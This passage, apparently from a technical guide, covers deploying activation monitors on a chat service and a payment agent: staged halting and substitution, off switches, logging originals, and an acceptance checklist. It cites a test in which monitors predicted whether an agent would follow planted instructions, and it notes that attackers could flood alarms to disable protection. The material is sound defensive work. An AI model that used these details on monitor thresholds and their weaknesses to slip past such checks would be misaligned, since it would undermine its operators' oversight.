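| After the second check | 45% | 30% | About 160 |
| Before the second check | 4.3% | 2.9% | About 2,600 |

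These figures are for independent alarms, so the operator needs more alarms if a few users cause many of them. The figures are also only for detecting a repair's benefit, and detecting that it spoils 1% of acceptable answers takes a larger sample.

Taking no action on an alarm is unacceptable if a single bad response could be disastrous. In the payment service, for example, the operator could pause every flagged payment and randomise only the wording of the confirmation message.

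The operator should increase in stages the share of traffic that gets the action, such as 5%, 25% and 95%. Keeping the last 5% on logging lets the operator check whether the action still helps months later, when the traffic has changed.

### Switching off and keeping the originals

The operator needs a switch that returns the service to logging without a new model release. A limit on the number of actions can trigger it automatically. The operator expects about 38 halts an hour in the chat service after the second check, so 200 would suggest a broken threshold or a new group of users. But an attacker who knows the limit could cause enough alarms to turn the protection off. The payment agent should therefore pause all payments when it reaches the same limit. The operator also has to decide in advance whether each service continues or stops if the monitor crashes.

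Once substitution begins, the log should keep the original activation, the substitute and both scores. If it kept only the substitutes, the flag rate would seem to fall even if the traffic was becoming more unusual, and nobody could test a new threshold on earlier flags. At a flag rate of 0.1% per token, storing both vectors takes about 8 gigabytes a day.

Only the first flagged activation in a response is fully original, because later ones reflect the first edit. New examples for the reference set should therefore come from responses to users who remain on logging, which contain no edits. Otherwise, the monitor's own substitutes would gradually enter the reference set and count as normal.

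### Acceptance checklist

Moving from logging to action first requires enough data to set a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* calculates that 95% confidence in a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 59 independent acceptable cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. An operator with fewer cases should stay with logging.

Even with enough data, a threshold may not keep its intended false-alarm rate on new traffic. In one test from the same paper, an agent read planted instructions and the monitors predicted whether it would carry them out. Thresholds meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of cases gave them on 18.7% to 20%. False-alarm rates also differed between groups of tasks. At a stricter threshold, one monitor had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used the messaging service Slack.

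Before a mode is switched on, the measurements in its row and in every row above it should exist. A service without a second check can skip the two rows for that check.

| Mode | Measurement | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | False-alarm rate on new, complete responses, overall and by language | Reviewers can handle the upper limit |
| Logging | Scores of bad and harmless responses of similar length | Bad responses score higher |
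| Logging | Recall on known bad responses | On record, even if low |
| Second check | Error rates on responses that triggered the first alarm | Precision clearly rises |
| Second check | Recall of both checks together | Few new kinds of failure lost |
| Halting | Precision in a random sample of alarms | Lower limit above c/(c + w·b) |
| Halting | Text shown and actions run before the halt | No irreversible action |
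| Halting | Randomised comparison with logging | Net gain, and no group that bears most of the cost |
| Halting | Test of the off switch | Service returns to its planned safe state |
| Substitution | Loss at flagged tokens and the 50 tokens after each | Small on ordinary text |
| Substitution | Repaired and spoiled answers in a blind review | Larger net gain than halting on the same alarms |
| Substitution | Answers to unusual questions with known solutions | No shift to the ordinary answer |
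| Substitution | Flag and alarm rates with the edits active | Thresholds recalibrated |
| Substitution | Original activations in the log | Operator can recompute every score |

Duan recommends revalidating activation monitors by default after fine-tuning. Until the new measurements are available, a chat service can return to logging, but the payment agent should ask for confirmation of every payment.
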